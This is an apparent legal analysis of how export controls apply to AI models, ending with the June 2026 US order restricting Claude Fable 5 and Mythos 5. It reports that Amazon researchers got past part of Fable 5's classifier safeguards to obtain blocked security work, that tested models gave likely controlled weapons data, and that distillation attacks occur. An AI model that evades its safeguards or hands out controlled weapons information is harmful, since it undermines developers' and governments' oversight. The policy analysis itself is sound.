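Weinstein and Wolf build their case on these provisions. They argue that the public debate about AI and export controls had focused on lists of items and companies and overlooked end-use controls already in force. They give the example of a foreign company planning to pass an American model to another foreign firm. If BIS sees a risk that the recipient will use the model to develop a missile, BIS can tell the company that it needs a licence, and then refuse to grant one. BIS could do this without defining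 a frontier model or setting a compute threshold.

They also argue that controls on what people do avoid the constitutional problem of prior restraint, in which a government stops speech before it happens, because an American remains free to publish the model. That seems right about publication, but a service can consist largely of speech, as when an engineer explains how to train a model. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court treated a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups as a regulation of speech, but upheld it. So controls on support might well survive a challenge too, though the government would have to justify them.

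Weinstein and Wolf concede that American controls don't reach AI development by people who neither know, nor have been told by BIS, that it could support weapons of mass destruction. The controls also don't reach work by foreigners abroad with foreign items outside American jurisdiction, or activity wholly within the United States that involves no foreign person. The first gap is the largest because it includes nearly all frontier development. A laboratory that trains a more capable general-purpose model makes many uses easier, typically with no particular weapons programme in mind.

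Congress widened the available powers in December 2022 to cover American support for any foreign "military, security, or intelligence service". Weinstein and Wolf thought the wider powers might suit AI if officials couldn't define a workable threshold for a list. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed using part of the new authority to extend the support rules to ordinary military users and to intelligence users. As of August 2026, section 744.6 did not include those additions.

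### A request from an aerospace institute

A hypothetical company in Seattle has an unpublished language model that is on no control list. An aerospace institute in China asks the company to fine-tune the model on the institute's engineering reports and send back the resulting weights. The company first checks the Entity List and similar lists of named organisations, and doesn't find the institute on any of them.

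The company then asks what the institute builds. Work on airliners would raise no problem under section 744.3, because an airliner is neither a rocket nor a drone. If the institute replies that it is designing a sounding rocket (a research rocket that carries instruments) with a range of 400 kilometres, the company needs a licence, even if the research is peaceful.

The institute might instead admit that the reports concern a drone but refuse to give its range. The company would still need a licence, because Section 744.3 also requires one when an exporter knows that the item will be used for a rocket or drone in a D:4 country but can't determine the range of that rocket or drone. This reverses the usual burden, but only once the exporter knows that there is a rocket or drone. If the institute says only "aerodynamics", the range provision doesn't yet apply, and the company is back to looking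 for red flags.

Fine-tuning a model makes its purpose easier to notice, because the company probably has to handle the training data. A thousand reports on how a blunt cone heats up as it re-enters the atmosphere are hard to reconcile with a project on passenger aircraft. The company could ask the institute to remove or encrypt whatever reveals the purpose, but arranging not to see the evidence counts as wilful avoidance under the definition of knowledge. A company that sold the institute an off-the-shelf copy would see much less evidence of the purpose.

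Section 744.6 also requires a licence for a service if the company's staff know that the work may assist a missile with a range of 300 kilometres or more. This would apply even if the company exported nothing American and tried to avoid the item controls by fine-tuning a Chinese open-weight model on the institute's own machines.

If the company applies under section 744.3, BIS considers case by case whether the export would make a material contribution to missile proliferation. If it would, BIS must refuse. Officials weigh factors including the exact use, the export's significance to the project, the country's proliferation record and any assurances from the institute. Significance is probably the hardest to judge, because it is not obvious how a model that saves engineers a few weeks of reading compares with a guidance system.

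### The same request in Europe, Britain and Japan

A German company with the same customer would start from Article 4 of the European Union's Regulation 2021/821, which covers unlisted items for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and missiles that can deliver them. It also covers items for certain military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods already exported without permission.

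Under American law, an exporter who knows of a prohibited use automatically needs a licence. The main difference in Europe is that the exporter must notify the national authority, which then decides whether to require one. If the authority has already informed the exporter of the risk, the exporter needs a licence. Member states may also require a licence from exporters who only have grounds for suspicion.

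Article 5 applies the same method to unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may serve internal repression or serious violations of human rights, a purpose the American weapons sections do not cover. A model would have to qualify as a cyber-surveillance item, though, which requires that it be specially designed to monitor people covertly. Article 9 lets a member state control unlisted items on grounds of public security or human rights, including through its own national list. Under Article 10, another member state can use that published list to require a licence, after informing the exporter that the items may be intended for a use of concern.

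Britain widened its military end-use control in 2022 and added China to the destinations. The government can now require a licence for most unlisted items going to armed forces, police or security services there, but for this wider group of exports it must inform the exporter first. Japan, by contrast, began in October 2025 to require exporters to most countries to judge for themselves whether specified higher-risk items might contribute to conventional weapons. Previously, they had mostly waited for the ministry to inform them. The ministry can now also inform exporters about shipments to close partners, in case the goods will be sent on elsewhere.

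| Control | What the exporter must know | Who decides that a licence is needed |
|---|---|---|
| US sections 744.2 to 744.4 | That a weapons use is certain or highly probable | The regulation itself, or BIS by notice |
| EU Article 4 | That the item is intended for a listed weapons or military use | The national authority, after the exporter notifies it |
| EU Article 5 | From its own checks, that a surveillance item is intended for repression or serious abuses | The national authority, after the exporter notifies it |
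| EU Article 10 | Nothing until informed | The authority, using another member's list |
| UK control on military, police and security users | Nothing until informed | The government |
| Japan, specified items since 2025 | That the use or the user raises a concern about conventional weapons | The regulation itself, or the ministry by notice |

An exporter who misjudges a customer bears more of the consequences under the American arrangement than under the British one. But the British government, which does all the judging, has to know about a deal to judge it, and a British company does not have to report a sale of ordinary software to a buyer it has no doubts about.

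### From weapons uses to data centres

In May 2025, on the day it announced that it would not enforce the worldwide licensing rule, BIS applied the catch-alls to AI training. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) found that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability-Based Enforcement*, a law firm's analysis, highlights the warning that chips may need a licence if foreign data-centre companies use them to train models for parties in those countries. BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training such models even if they had broken no rule.

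The guidance didn't ban anything new. Crowell & Moring, another firm, reads it as applying the existing prohibitions when there is knowledge that a model will be put to one of the weapons or military-intelligence uses. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) goes further and argues that the documents themselves give exporters "knowledge". That is probably too strong if it means that every chip seller now knows what every customer is doing, since the catch-alls concern the use of particular items. But a seller who has read the guidance, and whose customer trains large models for a Chinese company, will find it harder to claim that it was unaware of the risk.

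Proving the purpose of a training run was still difficult, because a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The rule of November 2026 avoids this problem by removing weapons use from the test. It is a hybrid control that combines a list, mainly of advanced chips and the computers that contain them, with an end-use test. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS reviews applications case by case.

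An older control, which BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates to November 2023, already required a licence to send such chips to these companies' own premises anywhere in the world. But BIS had taken the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new control leaves much of that position in place because it regulates the chips rather than the service. If a data centre in Malaysia begins to serve a large Chinese customer, the regulations treat the change in how its chips are used as an in-country transfer, even though no chip has moved.

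Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at more than 12,000,000 of total processing performance, the score American law uses to rate chips. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to linked ones that share work as one system, so an operator can't avoid it just by spreading a customer's work across a network of sites. About 2,500 chips at the list's minimum score of 4,800 would meet it, as would about 760 Nvidia H100s, which score about 15,800 each.

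The threshold of 12,000,000 is fairly low for training. The score multiplies operations per second, in trillions, by the length of the numbers in bits, so at 16 bits the threshold is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, it performs 3 × 10^17 operations per second. A model such as Kimi K2, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations, would need about 116 days on this hardware. A model at the 10^26 threshold of the old American entry would need more than ten years. The control can therefore affect customers well short of the frontier, including those who only want to run models.

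Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers and social media companies, are exempt because the Bureau of Industry and Security considers that they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption brings back some of the difficulty that the headquarters test avoids. An operator can look up where a customer's parent company is, but the same chips can rank videos or train a language model, and the operator may not see which the customer is using them for.

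Data centres already providing significant computing power to the affected companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The deadline applies to chips that operators may have bought years ago, when BIS's published opinions suggested that renting them out was lawful. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable, and expects companies to consider raising concerns during the comment period, which runs to January 2027.

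## Does teaching a foreign national or letting them query a model count as an export?

Under US law, teaching a foreign national can count as an export even if teacher and student are both in the United States. Letting a foreign national query a hosted model probably doesn't, although the Commerce Department took the opposite view in June 2026, when it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models.

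### Exports that never leave the country

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Suppose a Chinese engineer became a permanent resident of Canada and now works in Seattle on a temporary visa. If her employer shows her controlled technology, it is exporting that technology to Canada. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that the American arms rules also count every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, so under those rules the employer would be exporting to China too.

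The rule applies only to foreign persons, so it excludes some people born abroad. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Export (EAR 734.2(B)(1) and ITAR 120.17)*, American citizens, green card holders, and protected individuals such as refugees are not foreign persons. A student or worker on a temporary visa is a foreign person, however long they have lived in the United States.

Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a foreign person's inspection of an item counts as a release if it reveals technology or source code, and so does passing on technology or source code in speech or writing. Merely using an item does not. According to the University of Pittsburgh, a foreign person in the United States can operate a controlled item without a licence, though disclosing the technology behind it may require one. For example, a visiting student could run a listed instrument, but the laboratory might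 need a licence before showing the student the instrument's design drawings.

The regulation gives no reason for leaving out object code. The likely reason is that people can use a compiled program, like an instrument, without learning much about how it works, whereas a programmer can learn this by reading source code. The exclusion applies only inside the country, so emailing the same program to Beijing is an ordinary export of software.

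The deemed-export rule extends an existing licence requirement for a country to that country's nationals, without adding anything to the control list. If a list entry required a licence for China but not for Germany, a laboratory could show the technology to its German engineers without a licence but would need one to show it to its Chinese engineers. If no entry covers the technology, neither disclosure normally needs a licence.

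Since the repeal of entry 4E091, the deemed export rule has had little effect on model weights unless a catch-all control applies. But BIS can quickly impose a license requirement that affects all of a company's foreign staff by sending a single is-informed letter.

### Four people and one model

An Indian engineer at a Californian laboratory might copy a weights file to fine-tune the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself, and notes that a control on them would reach employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. But a person who opens the file sees billions of numbers and learns almost nothing from them, so it is odd to say that inspection "reveals" technology. Weights resemble object code in this respect. The words "otherwise transferring" probably cover the engineer's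 copy anyway, but only if weights are technology. If they are software that only a machine can read, the object-code exclusion might apply. Entry 4E091 avoided this problem by classifying weights as technology, but the entry's repeal has reopened the question.

The laboratory can also employ foreign staff to maintain its servers without releasing the weights to them, because the Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't treat access to a properly encrypted file as a release of its contents.

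The engineer then tells a Brazilian colleague how the laboratory keeps a long training run stable. This oral exchange is a release of technology, even though no file changes hands. Whether it needs a licence depends on the method. If the method is general know-how for training language models, no American list entry covers it. If it is "required", in the narrow sense of that word, for a listed military or surveillance system, the need for a licence depends on the colleague's nationality. If a professor explains the same method in a university catalogue course, the export rules don't apply, because they exclude information taught in such courses and their teaching laboratories.

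The same conversation in the laboratory's London office would be a deemed re-export to Brazil. BIS has relaxed the rule for offices abroad that are themselves authorised to have the technology. These offices may generally share it with permanent employees who are nationals only of certain allied countries. To share it with other permanent employees, they need further safeguards, such as a non-disclosure agreement and a check for substantial contacts with arms-embargoed countries.

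Suppose a visiting researcher from China uses an ordinary account in Boston to ask a hosted model for help with statistics. The researcher sends and receives text but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. This looks much more like operating an instrument than reading its design drawings. The answer could change if the laboratory gave the researcher documents on how it trained the model, or an interface that exposed enough of the model's inner workings to reveal its design.

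Finally, a customer in São Paulo sends the same questions through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The deemed-export rule doesn't apply because the customer isn't in the United States. The question is whether the developer has sent anything controlled out of the country, which depends on the customer's location, not citizenship. Only text crosses the border, since the weights stay where they are.

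### Why remote use has not counted as an export

BIS has dealt with remote use in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering a company's question about its own situation. In January 2009, BIS told a company that renting out computing power was not subject to the export rules, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore didn't have to ask about its customers' nationality. BIS added that non-public instructions or consulting on how to use the service would count as technology, and that a provider would still need a licence if it knew the service would directly assist certain weapons work.

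The 2009 opinion applies only partly to a hosted model, because an AI developer supplies the program and can usually read the prompts. The customers in the opinion brought their own programs, and the company said it couldn't see what they ran.

The 2011 opinion concerned a cloud provider's own staff. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) summarised it as finding that the provider needed no deemed-export licence for its foreign IT administrators.

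BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers a case much closer to API access. Foreign customers used a seller's software on American servers without downloading it. BIS concluded that no software was exported, and so found no basis for requiring a licence, even when foreign governments used certain restricted encryption software that was on the control list.

Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* calls this a "literalist view", since the foreign user can use the software just as they would a downloaded copy, apart from a slight lag. That seems a fair criticism of the policy. If a government is worried about what people can do with a program, keeping it on a U.S. server helps little, except that the owner can still cut them off. The criticism is less persuasive as a reading of the regulations, which control the movement of items and not the benefit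 that people get from them.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds an argument from a 2016 final rule, in which BIS explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. Potential access describes somebody who could have looked at the technology but didn't, whereas an API customer uses the model. BIS's reasoning is more useful here, because a release has to reveal the technology, and an ordinary answer from a model reveals very little about how its developer built it.

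The government could cite a newer provision on software licence keys to argue that API access is an export. Since December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has controlled these keys under the same list entry as the software they let people use, and an API key also lets its holder use software. But unlike an API user, a customer with a licence key typically already has a copy of the software. The provision also wouldn't help if BIS classed the model as technology rather than software.

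Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that companies have relied widely on the three opinions, which were still on BIS's website when the June order arrived. That doesn't make them binding for AI, since BIS warned in the 2009 letter that different facts could lead to different obligations, and an agency can change its position. But a company that read the regulations and all the published guidance in May 2026 would reasonably have concluded that API access was not an export.

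### Does distillation make access a release?

A possible reply is that access might be equivalent to release, because distillation lets a customer copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. Harvard Law Review expects the Commerce Department to argue this, and notes that Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of extracting its models' capabilities this way.

Enough answers from a model can transfer some of its capability, so the factual premise is at least partly sound. The claim that this amounts to a release in the legal sense is much weaker. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse engineering object code into something like the source code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code even though reverse engineering it is possible, if laborious. The comparison is imperfect, because distillation may be a good deal cheaper relative to the value of what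 it yields. Still, distillation produces new weights that behave somewhat like the old ones, while the original weights and most of the methods behind them stay secret.

The risk of distillation is also a weak reason to treat all access as a release. If useful distillation took a million answers, a researcher who asks 50 questions a day would need about 55 years to collect them. The risk comes from someone who runs thousands of automated accounts, and hardly at all from this researcher. It supports volume limits or a licence for bulk use better than a rule that every foreign national's first question is an export. Congress has also been looking at other remedies. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports on an October 2026 proposal to have NIST, the federal standards institute, help counter such attacks.

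### When the answer itself is technology

The other argument for control is that a model's answer might be controlled technology, even if the model isn't, when it contains information necessary to develop a listed item. The developer clearly sends the answer to the customer, so this argument avoids the dispute over whether the customer has received the model. BIS allowed for this possibility in 2014, when it wrote that there "may be export of technology" in the storefront case, but it didn't say when that would be the case.

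Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* begins by arguing that a missile schematic is equally dangerous in a leaked document and in a chat window, and that its treatment under the arms rules and the EAR doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine wrote it. That seems right, and little in the definitions contradicts it.

The Law Reform Institute, working with an expert on the arms rules, asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions. Every model gave information that would likely count as controlled technical data in at least one category of weaponry. The testers used no tricks to get round safeguards, so a determined user could probably have got more. But they didn't build anything to check that the information was correct. They also tested against the arms list rather than the Commerce list, so the result is only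 indirect evidence that models produce technology controlled under the EAR, where the narrow "required" test would exclude much general engineering advice.

Much also depends on the exclusion for published information. Models learn largely from public text, and an answer that repeats a textbook is no more controlled than the textbook. Just Security points out, convincingly, that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published. It also argues that a reply to one user is not itself a publication, but this matters only for new information, because a fact that is already public stays public when a model repeats it to one person.

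No official guidance settles who the exporter is when a user queries a model. Just Security argues that it has to be the company that developed and deployed the model, because the company decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company might be liable even if the user tricked the model. In 2009, BIS concluded that a provider of rented computers was generally not the exporter of data its customers generated on them, because the customers benefited from the export. That reasoning may not protect an AI developer, since the developer's own model writes the text.

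If some answers are controlled, a developer would need to know a lot about each one before sending it:

- whether the information falls under a list entry, which can take an expert hours to work out;
- whether anybody has already published it;
- where the user is, and what nationality the user has if they are in the United States.

Just Security gives the example of a model's answer that needs no licence for a Canadian in Canada, may be a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and may be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about their nationality and location. The problem also arises inside the laboratory, because foreign employees may work with unreleased models that have fewer safeguards. But the company knows who these employees are, and it can screen them and log their exchanges under a technology control plan, which is standard in defence firms and universities.

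The output theory is therefore the better of the two legal arguments, but it covers only particular answers. It gives a developer reason to block requests for radar designs, but it doesn't make answering a question about statistics an export. It supports a ban on all access only indirectly. As Rozenshtein argues, such a ban would need a preventive justification, namely that the developer's filters can't stop the dangerous answers. Harvard Law Review notes that the June letter named the models themselves and identified no controlled items that their answers would help anyone develop.

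### The bill that would settle it

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would give BIS clear authority over remote use. The bill would add "remote access" to the activities that export law can control, alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled or otherwise covered item through a network, from a different location than the item, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

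The definition would cover both the customer in São Paulo and the visiting researcher in Boston, because it depends on who the user is and how far they are from the server, not on whether a border is crossed. Like the deemed-export rule, it wouldn't by itself require a licence. BIS would still have to write a regulation specifying which items and users need one, and keep the responsible congressional committees informed while it did so.

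The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's page tracking the bill. It then went to the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, where it remained in August 2026. No Senate vote appears to have followed, and the bill is not law.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority today, but it is weak evidence. One chamber's vote in 2026 can't determine what Congress meant by "export" in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove a doubt. BIS's own conduct is better evidence. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025) notes that in 2023 BIS said it was worried about China renting the computing power it couldn't buy, and was still considering how to respond. That would be odd if BIS thought it could already require a license for the rental itself. The chip-based design of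 its November 2026 rule also suggests that BIS doesn't think it has this authority.

*US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes a June bill whose sponsors also argue that current controls restrict chip sales but don't adequately address remote use. The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, a much lighter measure than requiring a licence.

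### The same four people in other countries

Australia has moved closest to the American rule. Its Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 made it an offence to supply technology on Australia's defence and strategic goods list to a foreign person inside the country without a permit. Australian citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons, and the law exempts nationals of about 25 friendly countries as well as fundamental research. For the Indian engineer and the Brazilian colleague, the result would again depend on whether the list covers what they learn.

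Japan's export controls depend on residence rather than nationality. A resident of Japan needs permission to give listed technology to a non-resident, even within the country, but a foreigner who works at an office in Japan or has stayed for six months ordinarily counts as a resident. A researcher who settled in Tokyo could therefore be given listed technology without permission while still working for a foreign government. Since May 2022, a clarification has treated residents as non-residents for this purpose if they are bound by an employment or similar contract with a foreign government or company, get a large part of their income from a foreign government, or act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions.

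Japanese citizens can fall under these categories too. Governments worry about whom a person answers to, and this test addresses that more directly than a nationality test does. It is also harder to apply, because employers have to rely largely on what staff disclose about their money and obligations instead of checking a passport.

The European Union has no general deemed-export rule. Under Regulation 2021/821, whether sharing software or technology is an export depends on whether it leaves the Union's customs territory. Sending it out by email or telephone counts, as does making it available electronically to people outside. A company in Frankfurt that lets a customer in Jakarta download a listed weights file is exporting it. If the customer only sends prompts, the company doesn't seem to be making the model available in this sense, though an answer could still contain listed technology.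 The result for the model itself is similar under China's draft catalogue.

European law covers teaching mainly through separate rules on technical assistance, which includes instruction, advice and passing on skills. These rules can apply to someone visiting temporarily from outside the Union, so they could cover the visiting researcher but generally wouldn't cover a foreign engineer who lives in Munich. They require authorisation only when the assistance relates to a listed item and the authorities have told the provider that the item may serve one of the weapons or military uses in Article 4. A provider who already knows of such a use must notify the authorities, as an exporter must. The definition includes consulting by electronic means, so a regulator might try to apply it to a model's detailed advice on a listed missile component. The regulator could then restrict that advice because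 of how it might be used, without deciding whether the customer had received the model.

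## What happened when the United States restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same AI model, on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled security experts, and the company offered it only to a small number of partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that look like hacking attempts.

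Three days later, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use either model. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and public access didn't return until 1 July. Rozenshtein observes that this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

### From a bypass report to a shutdown

Some officials were uneasy before Fable 5 came out. In April, Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to 12 partners, then to about 40 more companies, and the administration later approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to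 Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past part of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to do some security work that the safeguards should have blocked. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on a scheduled call with White House officials, who encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary.

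The administration and Anthropic describe the next day differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

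The letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement expressly included deemed exports, so it also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in California.

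The letter did not bar Americans from using either model. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the only way it could comply immediately was to cut off everyone. A defence contractor can keep passport records for its employees, but Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Rozenshtein adds that a control on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

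The letter worked within five hours. The 2025 list entry for model weights gave companies four months to comply, and BIS never enforced it. But the letter was this fast because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled and chose to obey. Anthropic could not have recalled weights that customers already held.

### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown finds two substantive grounds in the letter. One is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, part of the military-intelligence control. The other is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, which concerns emerging technologies.

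Section 744.22(b) applies when there is an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence in China, Russia and a few other countries. Lutnick cited this risk in his letter, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn. But he didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable, as Harvard Law Review points out.

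It is hard to see why a provision about military intelligence in a few countries should require a licence for a nurse in Norway. The government could answer that the country limit applies to where an item may end up, not where it goes first. BIS can restrict a shipment to Norway if the goods are likely to continue to China. This argument fits a weights file, which any recipient can forward, better than an account on a hosted service, although a user could share the account or pass on the answers. Commerce would also have to find an unacceptable risk of diversion for every foreign person, including engineers Anthropic had hired and vetted itself.

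Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give the judgment about risk some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS normally uses is-informed letters against particular counterparties, for example to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to certain Chinese buyers. A letter about the South Korean company would have been much closer to that practice than one about everyone outside the United States.

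Section 4817(b)(1) has no such country limit. It lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies, for example by informing a person that a licence is required. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. But the power covers only technologies identified through the section's interagency process. BIS's general request for comments on AI in 2018 falls far short of identifying two commercial models as essential to national security.

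Commerce may have cited both provisions because the military-intelligence control has a fast procedure but a narrow purpose, while the emerging-technology power is broad but requires a slow process. A court might have let the government combine them, though a finding of risk under one provision doesn't obviously replace a missing step under the other. Both also require an export, and remote use of a hosted model probably doesn't count as one.

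Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible" on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group on law and AI, told Herrera and Nolan after publication that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Bullock also saw a possible free-speech problem, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software, because so many people used Fable 5. That defence seems weak, because users could query the model but not copy it or pass it on.

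Commerce had a more conventional option for the longer term. Mayer Brown notes that BIS could identify the technical parameters that worry it and publish a control in 0Y521, the temporary category it used for satellite-image software in 2020. Under such a control, all developers would have known which models needed a licence.

### The dispute over the risk

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration and formerly its AI czar, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" when he refused. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". A source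 familiar with the government's thinking told Axios the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, said that the government had given the company only verbal evidence. It added that the bypass had revealed a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. In Anthropic's later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model tested could do the same, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

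Anthropic chose and ran these tests itself, with a great deal of money at stake, but it has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that defenders ordinarily ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. The government published no evidence to the contrary. Anthropic therefore seems to have the stronger argument about this particular bypass. If Kimi K2.7 can do the same work, restricting Fable 5 would do little to keep that capability from Chinese military intelligence.

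Whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough is a separate question. Someone who finds a small gap may later find a bigger one, and Anthropic expects people to eventually discover universal jailbreaks, which unblock a wide range of harmful abilities. A cautious official might reasonably want to act before that happens. But Anthropic also thinks no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it warned that the government's standard would halt new releases across the industry.

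An administration official told Axios that Anthropic was treated differently because no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a minor bypass matters more when the model behind the safeguards is more dangerous. That standard is coherent, but Anthropic had no published version to consult before releasing Fable 5. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that the government hadn't objected.

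The lack of a published standard also made it hard to rule out a political motive. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court after refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. None of this proves that Commerce acted in bad faith, since the NSA's worries about Mythos predated the bypass. But with only one letter to one company to go on, outsiders can't check whether officials would have treated a rival the same way.

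### Kessler's testimony and the twelve questions

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, answered questions about the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

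Anthropic says that CAISI has since tested both the original and improved safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI does hold that view of the original safeguards, it is hard to reconcile with the decision to restrict the model. But CAISI may have reached this view only after the order, and strong safeguards can still be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model.

Kessler confirmed that the order did not go through an interagency review and said that it didn't need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS doesn't necessarily consult them about is-informed letters. His answer is reasonable for section 744.22(b) but less convincing for section 4817, which relies on several agencies to identify the technology.

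Four House members, two from each party, had already sent Lutnick a letter on 18 June with twelve questions, asking for answers by 26 June. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) reproduces the letter. The table summarizes the questions alongside what the letters, Kessler's testimony and the two sides' statements had made public by the end of July.

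| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| 1. What legal authorities does Commerce rely on? | The letter cites sections 744.22(b) and 4817(b)(1). |
| 2. Did it follow the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies? | Kessler said there was no interagency review. The letter was private. |
| 3. What facts show an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use? | None beyond general statements about the models' abilities |
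| 4. Which technical evaluations support the decision, and who took part? | Kessler pointed to CAISI, without details. |
| 5. Do other models have the same capability, and did Commerce test them to the same standard? | Anthropic says other models match what the bypass revealed. An official said none surpassed Mythos's level. |
| 6. When and how did officials first raise their concern? | On 12 June, but accounts of the timing differ |
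| 7. Did they first ask for a pause or a fix, and share their evidence? | They asked Anthropic to act. Anthropic says it got only verbal evidence. |
| 8–10. What are the criteria and timelines for withdrawing the requirement, restoring access or granting a licence? | None |
| 11. Who decides whether to restore access? | Lutnick issued the decisions. |
| 12. Will other developers get similar letters, or will Commerce make a general rule? | Kessler expected more rules on model releases but gave no timetable. |

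The gaps in questions 8 to 10 probably mattered most to Anthropic. It could apply for a licence or try to negotiate, but had no published test to meet in either case.

### How the restrictions ended

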